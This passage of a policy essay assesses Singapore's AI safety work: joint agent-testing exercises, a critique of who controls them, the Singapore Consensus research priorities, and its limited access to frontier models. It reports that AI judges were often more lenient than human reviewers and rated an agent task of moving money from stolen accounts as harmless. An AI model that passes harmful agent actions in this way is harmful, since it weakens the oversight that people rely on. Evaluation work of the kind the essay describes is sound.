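The most useful finding may be that the two models that judged the agents disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Companies that rely on AI to check other AI could make the same mistake. Both the agents and the judges are now well behind the best models, so the exact rates are out of date, but checking automatic judges against people is still useful.

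These exercises suit a small budget. Singapore supplied the software and coordination, while the other institutes contributed translators and reviewers whom Singapore would have struggled to hire itself. But the published figures omit all staff costs, so it is impossible to calculate what Singapore paid per result.

### Who controls a joint test

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) criticises how the network divides this work. It examines the roles of all ten member institutes in the three exercises and finds that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. There is also no record of Canada, a rich country, running one, so national income doesn't fully explain the division. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu,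 Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice their errors had little control over the judging.

Their remedy is to give every participant direct access to the models and have each lead at least one part of the work. Singapore would give up some control, and the exercises would probably be slower, but the results would be more convincing because a second institute could repeat a test instead of relying on the leader's output.

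The criticism concerns control, not the size of Singapore's budget. In one respect it reflects well on Singapore, because a state of six million people designed and ran tests that much larger countries depended on. But Adan and colleagues also say that independent testing requires lasting resources, and they consider project funding a poor basis for it. The Digital Trust Centre's grant ends in 2027 and no replacement has been announced, so Singapore's position is less secure than its leading role suggests.

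*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) is more favourable. It covers a red-teaming challenge that IMDA held in late 2024 with the organisation Humane Intelligence, in which participants looked for harms specific to Asia-Pacific languages and cultures. The paper argues that other countries could readily reuse the method and that the challenge produced data for new benchmarks. This is partly Humane Intelligence's assessment of its own work.

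Praise from companies needs the same caution. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, credits Singapore with helping to shape the global conversation on safe AI, and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann calls it a leader in responsible AI. Both spoke while announcing agreements with the government, and both companies sell AI there, so their willingness to cooperate is better evidence of Singapore's standing than their praise.

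### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore also brings researchers together. People from 11 countries attended the April 2025 meeting that produced the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities. Contributors came from American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Others came from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. All contributed as individuals, so the statement doesn't bind their employers.

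*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides AI safety research into three parts. Risk assessment includes more precise measurements and ways for outsiders to examine a model without being able to steal it. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it works as specified. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves. The document also identifies research that competitors could share with little harm to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information.

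The three parts cover almost the whole field, so nearly any safety project would fit in one of them. That probably made agreement easier, but it makes the document less useful to a funder choosing between projects. The document also excludes policy research and assigns no money or tasks.

The second meeting, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries and produced more specific advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth part, on preparing society for failures and misuse, and lists the most urgent research for seven policy areas, such as cyberattacks and child safety. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

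The 2026 document, which Singapore helped to publish as host, also makes a good argument for spending more on safety. It warns that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts and calls for more public and private money. Singapore's own budget shows the same imbalance, with a safety share of about 1% in the middle case.

### What convening can't replace

Even a small influence on other funders could be worth a lot. If the Consensus led the British institute to redirect 2% of its enlarged budget to more useful research, that would be worth about S$3 million a year, three quarters of the middle estimate for the Digital Trust Centre. The 2% is invented for illustration. Evidence of such influence would be a funder that changed its plans and named the Consensus as a reason.

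A small state may also be better than a large one at bringing people from different countries together. American and Chinese researchers might find it easier to meet in Singapore than in Washington or Beijing. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A month later, Wong suggested a pilot in which countries would share information on serious AI failures and near misses, as aviation authorities do.

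But a meeting can't show what an unreleased model can do. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that, at the event where he proposed the pilot, Wong pointed out that what is currently known about the safety of the most advanced models comes from their developers. Incident reports also arrive after something has gone wrong, or nearly has.

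Singapore's agreements don't yet give it the early access that the British institute has. Anthropic offers it no priority, and IMDA's agreement with Microsoft is to "explore ways" to get access to advanced models for testing (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but it may not be able to let Singapore test them before release. IMDA recognises that early access gives trusted partners time to strengthen their defences before attackers can use a new model.

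More money wouldn't guarantee access either, because developers decide whom to admit, but it would pay for people whose work gives developers a reason to grant it. Language testing is the best thing Singapore can offer, since a company releasing a model worldwide needs to know whether its safeguards work in Malay or Telugu, and few other governments can test this at scale. Singapore would still need secure computers and enough staff to finish the tests in the short time before a release.

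Another option is an independent global body that could audit AI systems, which Wong has proposed (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). It could give small states reliable results without each having to build a full testing team. But its members would have to pay for it, and Olson and Zeckhauser's theory predicts that they would pay too little.
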